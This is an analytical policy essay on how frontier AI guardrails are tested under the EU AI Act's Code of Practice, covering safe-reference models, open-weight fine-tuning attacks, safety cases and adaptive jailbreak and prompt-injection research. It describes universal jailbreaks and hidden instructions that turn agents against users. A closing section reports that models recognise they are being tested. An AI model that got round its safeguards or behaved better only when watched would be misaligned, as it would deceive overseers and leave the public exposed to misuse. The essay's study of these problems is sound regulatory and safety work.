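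Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market. The older model is the "safe reference model", and the newer one can qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, or know of any difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. Guardrails are part of this comparison, so an equally capable model with much weaker refusals should not qualify.

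Appendix 2 relieves a qualifying provider of only some duties. The provider can skip independent external evaluation and need not give outside testers access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates. The provider must still assess guardrails under attack, but need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. If the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

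Under this route, a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment. The provider needs good information about the old model and must have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The weak point is that a provider might lack such grounds only because it never tested the old model's guardrails.

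Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may also put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for support with external evaluation. They are not exempt from testing their guardrails, which makes sense for safety because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company makes it. Still, a small firm may find it hard to pay for state-of-the-art tests, and the AI Office "may" provide support but is not committed to doing so.

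### Three invented providers

An example shows how much a provider has to test. Suppose three companies have each trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and signed the Code. Harbour and Meadow run their models on their own servers, while Commons publishes its model's parameters. The Code requires each company to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. All three define a cyber tier that a model reaches if, with its guardrails off, it takes over a well-defended company network in at least half of test runs.

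Harbour's model succeeds in 90% of runs, so Harbour cannot argue that the model is harmless. Its case for release relies on an input filter, trained refusals and an output filter, with the strongest cyber features reserved for vetted customers. Harbour must test all of these safeguards under attack. It should test them together as well as separately, because separate tests would not show how often the same requests get past all of them. Suppose the input filter misses 5% of harmful requests, the refusals fail on 10% and the output filter misses 20%. If the failures were independent, only 0.1% of harmful requests would get past all three. If every harmful request that got past the input filter also got past the other two, the figure would be 5%.

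Harbour also has to check whether people can bypass its vetting, for instance with a stolen account. It needs to test for fine-tuning attacks only if it lets customers train the model further, since outsiders have no other way to change the parameters.

Meadow's model fails in all 20 of its test runs. Its true success rate could still be above zero, since a model that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 independent runs. Meadow treats 14% as a plausible upper limit and adds a safety margin of 20 percentage points. The total of 34% is below the tier, so Meadow can argue that the cyber risk would be acceptable even if every guardrail failed.

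Meadow must therefore put most of its effort into the capability evaluation. Its testers should remove the refusals and draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as likely misusers would, or the result of 0 out of 20 means little. For cyber risk, a brief check that the guardrails work as planned may then be enough. Meadow must repeat the argument for each other risk, because a model that is poor at hacking may be very good at manipulating people. If Meadow later gives the model new tools and the model's success rate rises to 60%, Meadow will need tests like Harbour's before releasing the change.

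Commons has a model as capable as Harbour's, but it cannot rely on filters once people download the model. It has to test how much skill, data and computing power someone would need to train away the refusals. If testers can get the model to give dangerous help again after a day of cheap training, the refusals offer very little protection against a determined attacker, and Commons has to judge the release as though the model had no guardrails.

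| Provider | Capability with guardrails off | What the case for release relies on | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Reaches the tier | Filters, refusals and vetted access | Attacks on the full system and each layer |
| Meadow | Well below the tier | The model's lack of capability | Capability evaluation with refusals removed |
| Commons | Reaches the tier | Safeguards that remain in the parameters | Fine-tuning attacks on the published version |

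### Guardrails for open-weight models

Article 55 applies in full to open-weight models. Article 54, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, also requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union unless its model is open-source and does not present systemic risk.

The Code lists release strategy as a possible source of risk and also refers to it in Measure 5.1. An open-weight developer might read the reference in Measure 5.1 as a concession, since nobody can expect it to run filters on other people's computers. But if publishing the model's weights disables the filters, the remaining safeguards have to reduce more of the risk.

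Publication is also hard to undo. If Harbour finds a risk has become unacceptable, it can withdraw its model within minutes by changing its own servers. Commons can take down its download page but cannot delete the copies people already have. Its safety margin therefore has to cover attacks that people may invent years later. The Code mentions one option of holding back the parameters at first and offering access only through the company's servers, which would give Commons time to learn from real use.

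Research on whether safeguards can survive in models with published parameters has had mixed results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that safeguards added after a model's main training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the parameters. They instead removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods withstood, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

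This is encouraging for open-weight developers, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small by frontier standards. Filtering may be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming and network administration, which developers want their models to have.

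Tests of tamper resistance can give misleading results. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test, such as a different random seed, could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail. A single failed attack on Commons's model would therefore be poor evidence that its safeguard is durable. Commons would need many varied attempts, preferably by people who wanted to break the safeguard.

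A developer can also assume that the guardrails will fail and measure the risk that remains. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuning gpt-oss before its release to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold. This is probably the best example of showing safety by other means, because the argument did not depend on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests. The approach works only if the unguarded model is weak enough, so it would help Meadow but not Commons.

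### Marginal risk and the case for openness

Commons could still argue that its release adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already exists. If people can already download an equally capable model without guardrails, an attacker gains almost nothing from a second one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open models should be judged by their marginal risk relative to existing technologies and defences. They also concluded that the research then available was insufficient to say how large that risk was.

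The Code gives this approach some support. Its description of cyber risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and a model can hardly lower a barrier that another model has already removed. The commitment on preventing theft goes further and exempts any model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

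The commitment on guardrails has no such exemption. The drafters knew how to write one, so they probably did not intend marginal risk to excuse a provider automatically. There is a practical reason for the difference. People must know how to install and run a dangerous model that they download for free, while anyone can use a popular chatbot, so guardrails on the chatbot can still prevent harm by people who would never set up a model themselves.

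Small increases in risk can also add up unnoticed if each model is compared only with the latest rival. If five successive releases each raise the risk by 10% over the last, no single step looks alarming, but the total risk rises by 61%. A fixed limit on acceptable risk would catch this cumulative increase.

Developers also point to the benefits of openness. In his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because many people can scrutinise them and because wide access keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Outside scrutiny helps researchers find weaknesses, and defenders can run an open model on sensitive data without sending it to anyone. But even when researchers find a flaw quickly, the provider cannot always fix copies that people have already downloaded. In 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to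 be careful about what it open-sourced.

### Whether any alternative avoids guardrail testing

If a model has the dangerous capability, as Harbour's does, a provider using an alternative to guardrail testing has to show that the risk would be acceptable even if the guardrails failed, and few arguments can show that.

Restricting the model to vetted customers reduces the number of possible attackers, but vetting is itself a guardrail, and its value depends on how well it keeps unvetted people out. A provider can also meet the Code's conditions by not releasing the model. It would then not need to test public safeguards, but it would still have to consider the risks of its own internal use.

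Filtering the training data might remove the capability, which would put Harbour in Meadow's position. Harbour would then have to check whether fine-tuning or a search tool brought the capability back. It could call this a capability evaluation, but it would be testing whether a safeguard holds under attack.

The Code also mentions techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". In principle, a mathematical proof could replace thousands of attempted attacks, but it is hard to define what the proof should show. A proof can establish that a program never writes outside its memory, but whether a model's answer helps with a cyberattack depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they will do with the answer. If providers proved something narrower, they would still have to test whatever the proof did not cover.

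A provider could also use a good record in use as evidence. If Harbour had run similar filters for a year, it could learn things from its logs of blocked and successful attacks that a laboratory test would miss. But this would still be evidence about guardrails, and it comes too late for a new kind of model. A lack of known incidents may also mean only that nobody detected them.

The two remaining arguments are that the model adds little marginal risk and that society's own defences are strong enough. Either could in theory make guardrails irrelevant to the decision. A provider might show that an equally dangerous model is already in wide use, or that defenders have already fixed the weaknesses its model can exploit. Both claims are difficult to prove for a frontier model, which is by definition among the first to have its capabilities. Even if the provider proved one of them, Article 55(1)(a)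 would still require it to test the model adversarially in some form.

Flexibility creates a problem for the regulator even when the provider's alternative is sound. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it relies on for enforcement, because providers partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would suit the flexible view, since providers could still choose their methods but would have to state the consequences of those choices.

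A provider's claims may be false even when it discloses them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and other civil society groups warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including evaluation results. Verification is most needed when a provider uses unusual methods, because the AI Office cannot compare the results with those of other providers and may have to repeat the work itself.

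## The view that regulators should judge a reasoned argument, not a score

Even if the AI Office could verify every test result that providers reported, it would still have to decide whether the guardrails were good enough. Suppose that Harbour, the invented provider whose model can take over company networks, reports that expert testers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak. That might deter a casual attacker, but a criminal gang could spend 40 hours in a week. The AI Office can learn little from the figure until Harbour states whom the guardrails have to stop, how much risk it would accept, and why guardrails that took testers 40 hours to break keep the risk below that level.

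On this view, the regulator should ask for that explanation and judge it as a whole. Engineers call such a document a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces have since adopted them.

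AI companies have also taken up the idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of case a developer can make about misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that its model isn't capable of serious harm, as the invented company Meadow could. In a control case, the developer accepts that its model has the dangerous capability but argues that mitigations prevent misuse. Harbour needs a control case, and its main evidence would be guardrail tests.

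### The UK principles, step by step

The UK's AISI proposed a procedure for building such an argument in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps ("safeguard" is the institute's word for a guardrail):

1. State what the guardrails must achieve. A usage policy might forbid users to carry out cyberattacks. The developer turns this into a requirement that the guardrails must prevent users from being able to do so, and ideally adds which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. Testers can check a requirement of this kind, whereas a policy only tells users how to behave.
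2. List the guardrails. Some act on people who already have access, like Harbour's filters, and some keep people out, like its vetting of customers. Others keep the rest effective over time, for instance by retraining the filters on newly discovered jailbreaks. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope.
3. Gather evidence that the guardrails are sufficient. This could include attacks by experts on one guardrail or all of them together, checks against existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.
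4. Plan regular reassessments as new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write a justification. AISI recommends showing it to relevant third parties for criticism and sees value in publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

Writing down the requirement before testing makes it harder for a developer to adjust it to fit the results.

The last step is the hardest, and the institute's summary gives no formula for it. In May 2025, AISI returned to the problem in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, asking which measures of guardrail strength developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. It offered a worked example as one possible answer.

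### From testers' hours to an estimate of harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example, in which a hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant through its own servers. The attackers have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer's main claim is that the assistant, with its guardrails on, does not raise the expected harm above a set threshold. The developer could measure harm in deaths a year, for example, or in financial damage.

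Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need to ask. Testers then try to get answers, using anything a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

Each tester's result is a curve relating hours spent to requests fulfilled, which contains more information than a single figure of 40 hours. One tester may need 40 hours to get the first answer, then get a hundred more in minutes because the same jailbreak works on those requests too. Another may need 40 hours for every answer, which would discourage an attacker far more.

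Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore lets testers keep their accounts, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time a real user would have lost. A second team measures this time by trying to get around the identity checks.

The developer then uses the curves in what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model:

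expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*. The developer calculates the harm in a world without the assistant and in a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

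In this model, guardrails work by delaying success. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and can use 10 a day. With an unguarded model, that takes 20 days. If getting past the guardrails adds 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 60. The guardrails reduce harm only to the extent that people give up before then.

Better jailbreaks would make the estimate out of date, so testing continues after release, and the developer commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a worst case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the guardrails useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices needed time to complete a dangerous project, so a correction within a month was fast enough.

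The argument works only for harms that take a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to make a case for harms that need only a few requests or a few days. Cyberattacks may be among these, since GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day to take over AISI's practice network. If a jailbreak gave the public that ability, a month would be far too long.

The calculation is only part of the safety case. The developer also has to defend several claims about it, including these:

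- The assistant does not create a comparable risk by some other route.
- The harmful requests in the test represent those that novices would make.
- The guardrails in the test were no stronger than those in use.
- The testers were more competent than novices, had at least the same resources and had good reason to try hard.
- The model behaved in the test as it does in public use.

If one of these claims is false, the real risk may be higher than the estimate. A reviewer can check some of them directly, for instance by comparing the filters in the test with those in the product. For others, such as the claim that the requests are representative, the only evidence in the example is "expert assessment", so the reviewer would need to know who the experts were and how they reached their view. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain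 parameters".

### An invented example

A simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how such an argument can go wrong. Each year, 1,000 people consider using Harbour's model to attack a company. Harbour's testers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak, and Harbour estimates that 5% of these people, or 50, would persist that long. Its account monitoring stops 80% of those 50, so 10 get the help they want. Harbour has decided it could accept up to 30.

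Then someone posts a working jailbreak online. Misuse now takes much less effort, so 600 of the 1,000 people persist. Monitoring still stops 80% of them, but 120 get through.

| Assumptions | Persist | Stopped by monitoring | Remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour's original estimate | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Twice as many would-be misusers | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Monitoring fails completely | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Someone shares a jailbreak | 600 | 480 | 120 |
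| Someone shares a jailbreak, and monitoring stops only half | 600 | 300 | 300 |

Harbour's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that each misuser has to find a jailbreak alone. Harbour could be wrong by a factor of two about the number of misusers and still stay within its limit. Even if monitoring failed completely, fewer than half as many people would get through as with the shared jailbreak. Harbour would have to stop more than 98% of the 600 to bring the number back down to 10 through monitoring alone.

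In practice, monitoring would probably become less effective. Someone who spends 40 hours looking for a jailbreak leaves a long record of blocked requests, while someone who copies one may succeed on the first attempt. The 80% figure is based on people searching for a jailbreak and may not hold for people copying one.

Harbour can limit the damage by closing the jailbreak quickly. If it takes a month, the jailbreak raises the year's total by about nine people, to 19. Harbour would exceed its limit of 30 if shared jailbreaks were open for a little over two months in total. These figures assume that attempts are spread evenly over the year, but news of a jailbreak could attract many people at once. Clymer and colleagues make a similar simplification in their simulation. Still, the calculation suggests that Harbour should devote less of its safety case to the 40-hour result and more to how fast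 it can find and close a shared jailbreak.

### What companies have published

Companies have published parts of such arguments for real models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these are meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect the parameters from theft.

In a related document, Anthropic first describes the threat. Attackers would probably need a jailbreak, and the company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which draw out accurate, detailed answers to most questions in a domain. Its "safeguards plan" includes classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time and more powerful classifiers that separately look for jailbreak attempts. This closely follows AISI's first two steps.

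A safety case could be sound for lone criminals but offer no assurance about a foreign intelligence service. In a later review of its safety policy, Anthropic credited the policy with encouraging it to develop stronger safeguards, but the company had also recognised that high robustness against misuse by states would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone.

OpenAI's safety framework requires an internal Safeguards Report, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes what it must contain. The report must match each way that severe harm could occur with the guardrails against it, and detail how well those guardrails work. An internal group then judges whether the guardrails are sufficient. If a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable guardrails, OpenAI would keep its own more protective than the rival's. A regulator would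 need to know whether the company was using this relative standard or a fixed limit on risk.

Other organisations have tried to make guardrails easier to compare. In 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether guardrails are effective. It recommends that developers assess each major version of a deployment separately, because the same model may have different guardrails on different platforms. It also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of evidence to show whether a deployment is adequately protected against particular attackers.

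The research organisation FAR.AI relies more on a score. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each model and each type of danger. This lets a regulator compare companies quickly, which is difficult with separately written safety cases. FAR.AI also found that guardrails vary greatly between companies, so attackers who fail with one model, like 990 of Harbour's 1,000 would-be misusers, could look for another that will help them. But the leaderboard's cost estimates don't by themselves show what cost would be high enough for a particular release.

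Without an agreed form of review, officials may have to improvise. When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public in 2026, government officials feared that people could bypass its safeguards. They raised this concern informally, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*. A written safety case would have given them specific claims to dispute.

### What a safety case would add to a Model Report

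The Code already requires much of what a safety case contains. Signatories must give a "detailed justification" for accepting the risks, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, develop risk scenarios, and explain their assumptions about how people will use the model. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, since Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs listed by Samwald and colleagues, co-authored *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposed that regulators could use safety cases to assess compliance.

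But the Code does not require signatories to connect these parts in a single argument. A provider could put its justification in one chapter and its test results in another, and leave the AI Office to work out which result supports which claim. The Code also accepts purely qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate". Harbour could write that its testers needed 40 hours and that the remaining risk was moderate. In a safety case, it would have to show how it got from 40 hours to 10 successful misusers, and the AI Office would see that the calculation leaves out shared jailbreaks.

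A safety case could also make the conditions of failure more precise. For example, Harbour could write that its justification fails if shared jailbreaks have been open for more than two months in a year, which Harbour can measure and the AI Office can check. This would be more useful than writing that the justification fails if new jailbreaks appear, because they always do.

An explicit argument would help the AI Office most when a signatory's test results arrive after its justification, because the office could tell which results mattered most and ask for those first. The office probably cannot require a safety case, since a justification can be detailed without being one.

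### Objections and replies

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that people who have to write a safety case will start looking for reasons their model is safe. The company will also want to look good, and Greenblatt expects it would probably not stop if it failed to make a convincing case. Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the best evidence on both sides, with review by outside experts who have no conflict of interest.

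One reply is that developers should bear the burden of proof. A company can avoid looking for evidence of danger, so a regulator that waits for such evidence may wait too long. If the company has to demonstrate safety, a lack of evidence of safety counts against the release. Greenblatt accepts the principle but expects developers to submit bad safety cases, and doubts that a bad case would trigger strong action.

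That doubt is weaker in the EU than under a purely voluntary scheme, because signatories may release a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and the Commission can enforce the Act. But this difference matters only if the AI Office is willing to reject a poor argument. The two proposals are also compatible, since Greenblatt suggests that a risk report could include a safety case for reviewers to criticise. The AI Office could ask Harbour for its best argument and the strongest evidence against that argument.

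Independent reviewers cannot fully correct for a provider that sets its own target. Harbour chose its limit of 30, and even a flawless argument that it stays below 30 would not show that 30 is acceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) argued in its response to draft US guidance that developers should not set risk thresholds alone. The Code also leaves this choice to signatories, so a regulator that relied on safety cases would have to examine the limit as closely as the argument for meeting it.

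A different objection is that the inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how many people would misuse Harbour's model or how long they would persist. Multiplying several guesses can produce a precise-looking number that means very little. A reviewer who is 90% confident in each of five independent claims should be only about 59% confident in a conclusion that requires all five.

Defenders can reply that a provider makes these guesses anyway. By releasing a model because testers needed 40 hours, Harbour implicitly assumes that few misusers will persist that long. A safety case would state that assumption so that others can challenge it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes handling the uncertainty by estimating confidence in the individual claims at the base of the argument. A provider can also choose pessimistic values, although Clymer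 and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

Harbour's figures are good enough to show that shared jailbreaks matter more than the exact number of misusers, but not that 10 people will get through rather than 40. The AI Office should therefore be wary of a case that only just meets its limit.

Reviewers may also approve a safety case because it is long and well organised. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that exist mainly to confirm a decision. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could produce such documents, because their safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they did not crash in testing. For Harbour, this would mean explaining why it trained a model with dangerous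 cyber skills, and whether it could have left some of them out.

Independent review helps if reviewers have to look for the weakest claim instead of checking that every heading is there. In Harbour's case, they might ask what happens when someone shares a jailbreak, then ask for records of how quickly Harbour has closed earlier ones. This takes time and expertise, and Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list the capacity to review such cases as a challenge for governments. AISI, which has done much to promote safety cases, acknowledges that it does not yet know the best way to write them for frontier AI.

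Feakins and colleagues also note that safety and security cases have historically been separate fields. Engineers can test a jet engine against bird strikes because birds do not adapt to its design, but attackers search guardrails for weak points and share what they find. A safety case for guardrails can therefore go out of date much faster than one for an engine. Harbour's safety case would need someone to watch for the stated conditions of failure, and a commitment to restrict access if any occurred.

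## The view that guardrail tests prove too little

A safety case for guardrails still depends on test results, and some researchers doubt that those results show much. Testers have a few weeks before a release to try the attacks they can think of, while attackers have months afterwards to study the finished product and may need only one success. On this view, a regulator learns from a passed test how well the guardrails resisted past attacks, which is a poor guide to how well they will resist new ones.

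Among those who hold this view, security researchers have mostly called for harder tests, while policy writers such as Martino Lena object more to providers deciding what counts as safe.

### Attackers who adapt

In a fixed test, testers run a list of attacks prepared in advance. In an adaptive test, they change their attacks based on how the guardrail responds, until one works or they run out of time. Real attackers can adapt, so a fixed test may make the guardrail look stronger than it is.

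Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

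Only two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks, and the team's best attack success rates against those two were 98% and 100%. Most of the others target prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. This threat differs from a user seeking harmful help, though developers use similar training and filters against both.

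Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers, who did even better than the software. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The team concludes that success on fixed tests gives "only a false sense of security". However, they gave their automated attacks a great deal of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results show that a well-resourced attacker can defeat these defences, but not that doing so takes few resources.

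*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller gap when it compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that looked strongest in the fixed test let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, so a regulator that ranked defences by the fixed test could have preferred one that was worse than average against adaptive attacks.

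Even a failed adaptive attack may show very little about how robust a defence is. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, reports attacks on it by software that is supposed to learn from its failures. The software got no useful signal about which attempts were closer to succeeding, so it could not improve them. *RAISED* does not count these runs as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks, but a less careful developer could have presented the same runs as a success.

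### What outside testers have found

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Once jailbroken, the systems gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as a similarly capable model without guardrails would have. But the effort required varied a great deal, as the first two rows below show.

The other rows come from The Decoder's report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AISI was one of several testers of Fable 5 and carried out the other tests itself.

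| System | Harmful requests | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness |
| Another leading system, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
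| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber, among others | Thousands of hours, across all testers | No universal jailbreak by 12 June 2026 |

The times are not directly comparable. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and immediately see how the filters had classified each attempt. Ordinary attackers don't have this access, so they would probably need longer. Still, the jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and they appeared to leave the model's skills intact.

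Protection is also uneven within a single company's products. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A provider that reported only its biology result could therefore give a misleading picture. A regulator also cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected. In data from a public competition, AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

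GPT-5.6 is an example of how differently the same guardrails can perform in different tests. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 fixed attacks on each of four models for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. It called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous subject. A thousand random combinations of known techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 500 combinations chosen by experts produced 385 and 231, respectively. Neither method produced any for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

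OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time for automated attacks. The best universal jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before repairs and 0% afterwards. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, so a regulator that saw only FAR.AI's result and OpenAI's 0% would have had a far too favourable view of the model. FAR.AI had deliberately left out adaptive attacks, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that a clean result "is not a certificate of safety".

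Public competitions allow many more people to attack the models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

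The contest concerned prompt injection, and participants could see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would, so its results are weak evidence of how often misuse succeeds. They are more useful for judging the risk from shared jailbreaks, because some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies. If a shared jailbreak also worked on rival models, several providers could simultaneously face the jump in misuse that Harbour did.

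The organisers planned to repeat the contest with new scenarios because fixed tests go out of date quickly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they had held it several more times by August 2026.

Fable 5 is the best counterexample to the sceptics' record, since extensive testing found no universal jailbreak, but narrower weaknesses remained. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to elicit 7,826 harmful aims from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Both models resisted most attacks, but their remaining weakness was larger than the averages suggested.

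### Who decides what counts as a failure

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's guardrails, and on 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

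Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. The bypass led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities, but less capable models could find the same ones. Anthropic said that if regulators recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. According to SecurityWeek, the company had also disputed another alleged jailbreak in the week of the launch.

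Anthropic may well have been right about the Amazon report. A sceptic would still object that Anthropic was judging how serious the failure was while selling the model, and that after thousands of hours of testing, the company and the government had no shared way to settle the matter.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the highest score on the last criterion, but if it adds nothing to existing tools, its overall rating is zero however widely it has spread. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall because rival models have caught up. That makes sense for measuring the harm one company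 adds, but it could hide a rise in the danger from all models combined.

Martino Lena gives a less obvious example of a provider's discretion. When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a capability evaluation, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Lena accepts that this is defensible, but it is still a choice about which mistake to risk, and OpenAI did not distinguish it from a technical decision in its system card. Hiring more experts would not remove such choices, because the experts would still grade the model against the provider's standards.

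Providers also decide when to stop testing. OpenAI worked to fix the specific GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that AISI had reported and released the model, although AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5's guardrails after AISI jailbroke the model, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Better testing alone cannot answer this objection, because someone must still decide how much testing is enough.

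### Whether models behave differently in tests

A test would also be misleading if the model recognised it and behaved better than usual. There is good evidence that models sometimes recognise tests. In AISI's sabotage tests, GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 3.2% of ordinary runs, and in 9% of runs that began with sabotage already under way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast reports that Apollo's figure for GPT-6 Astra was 41.1% at high reasoning effort.

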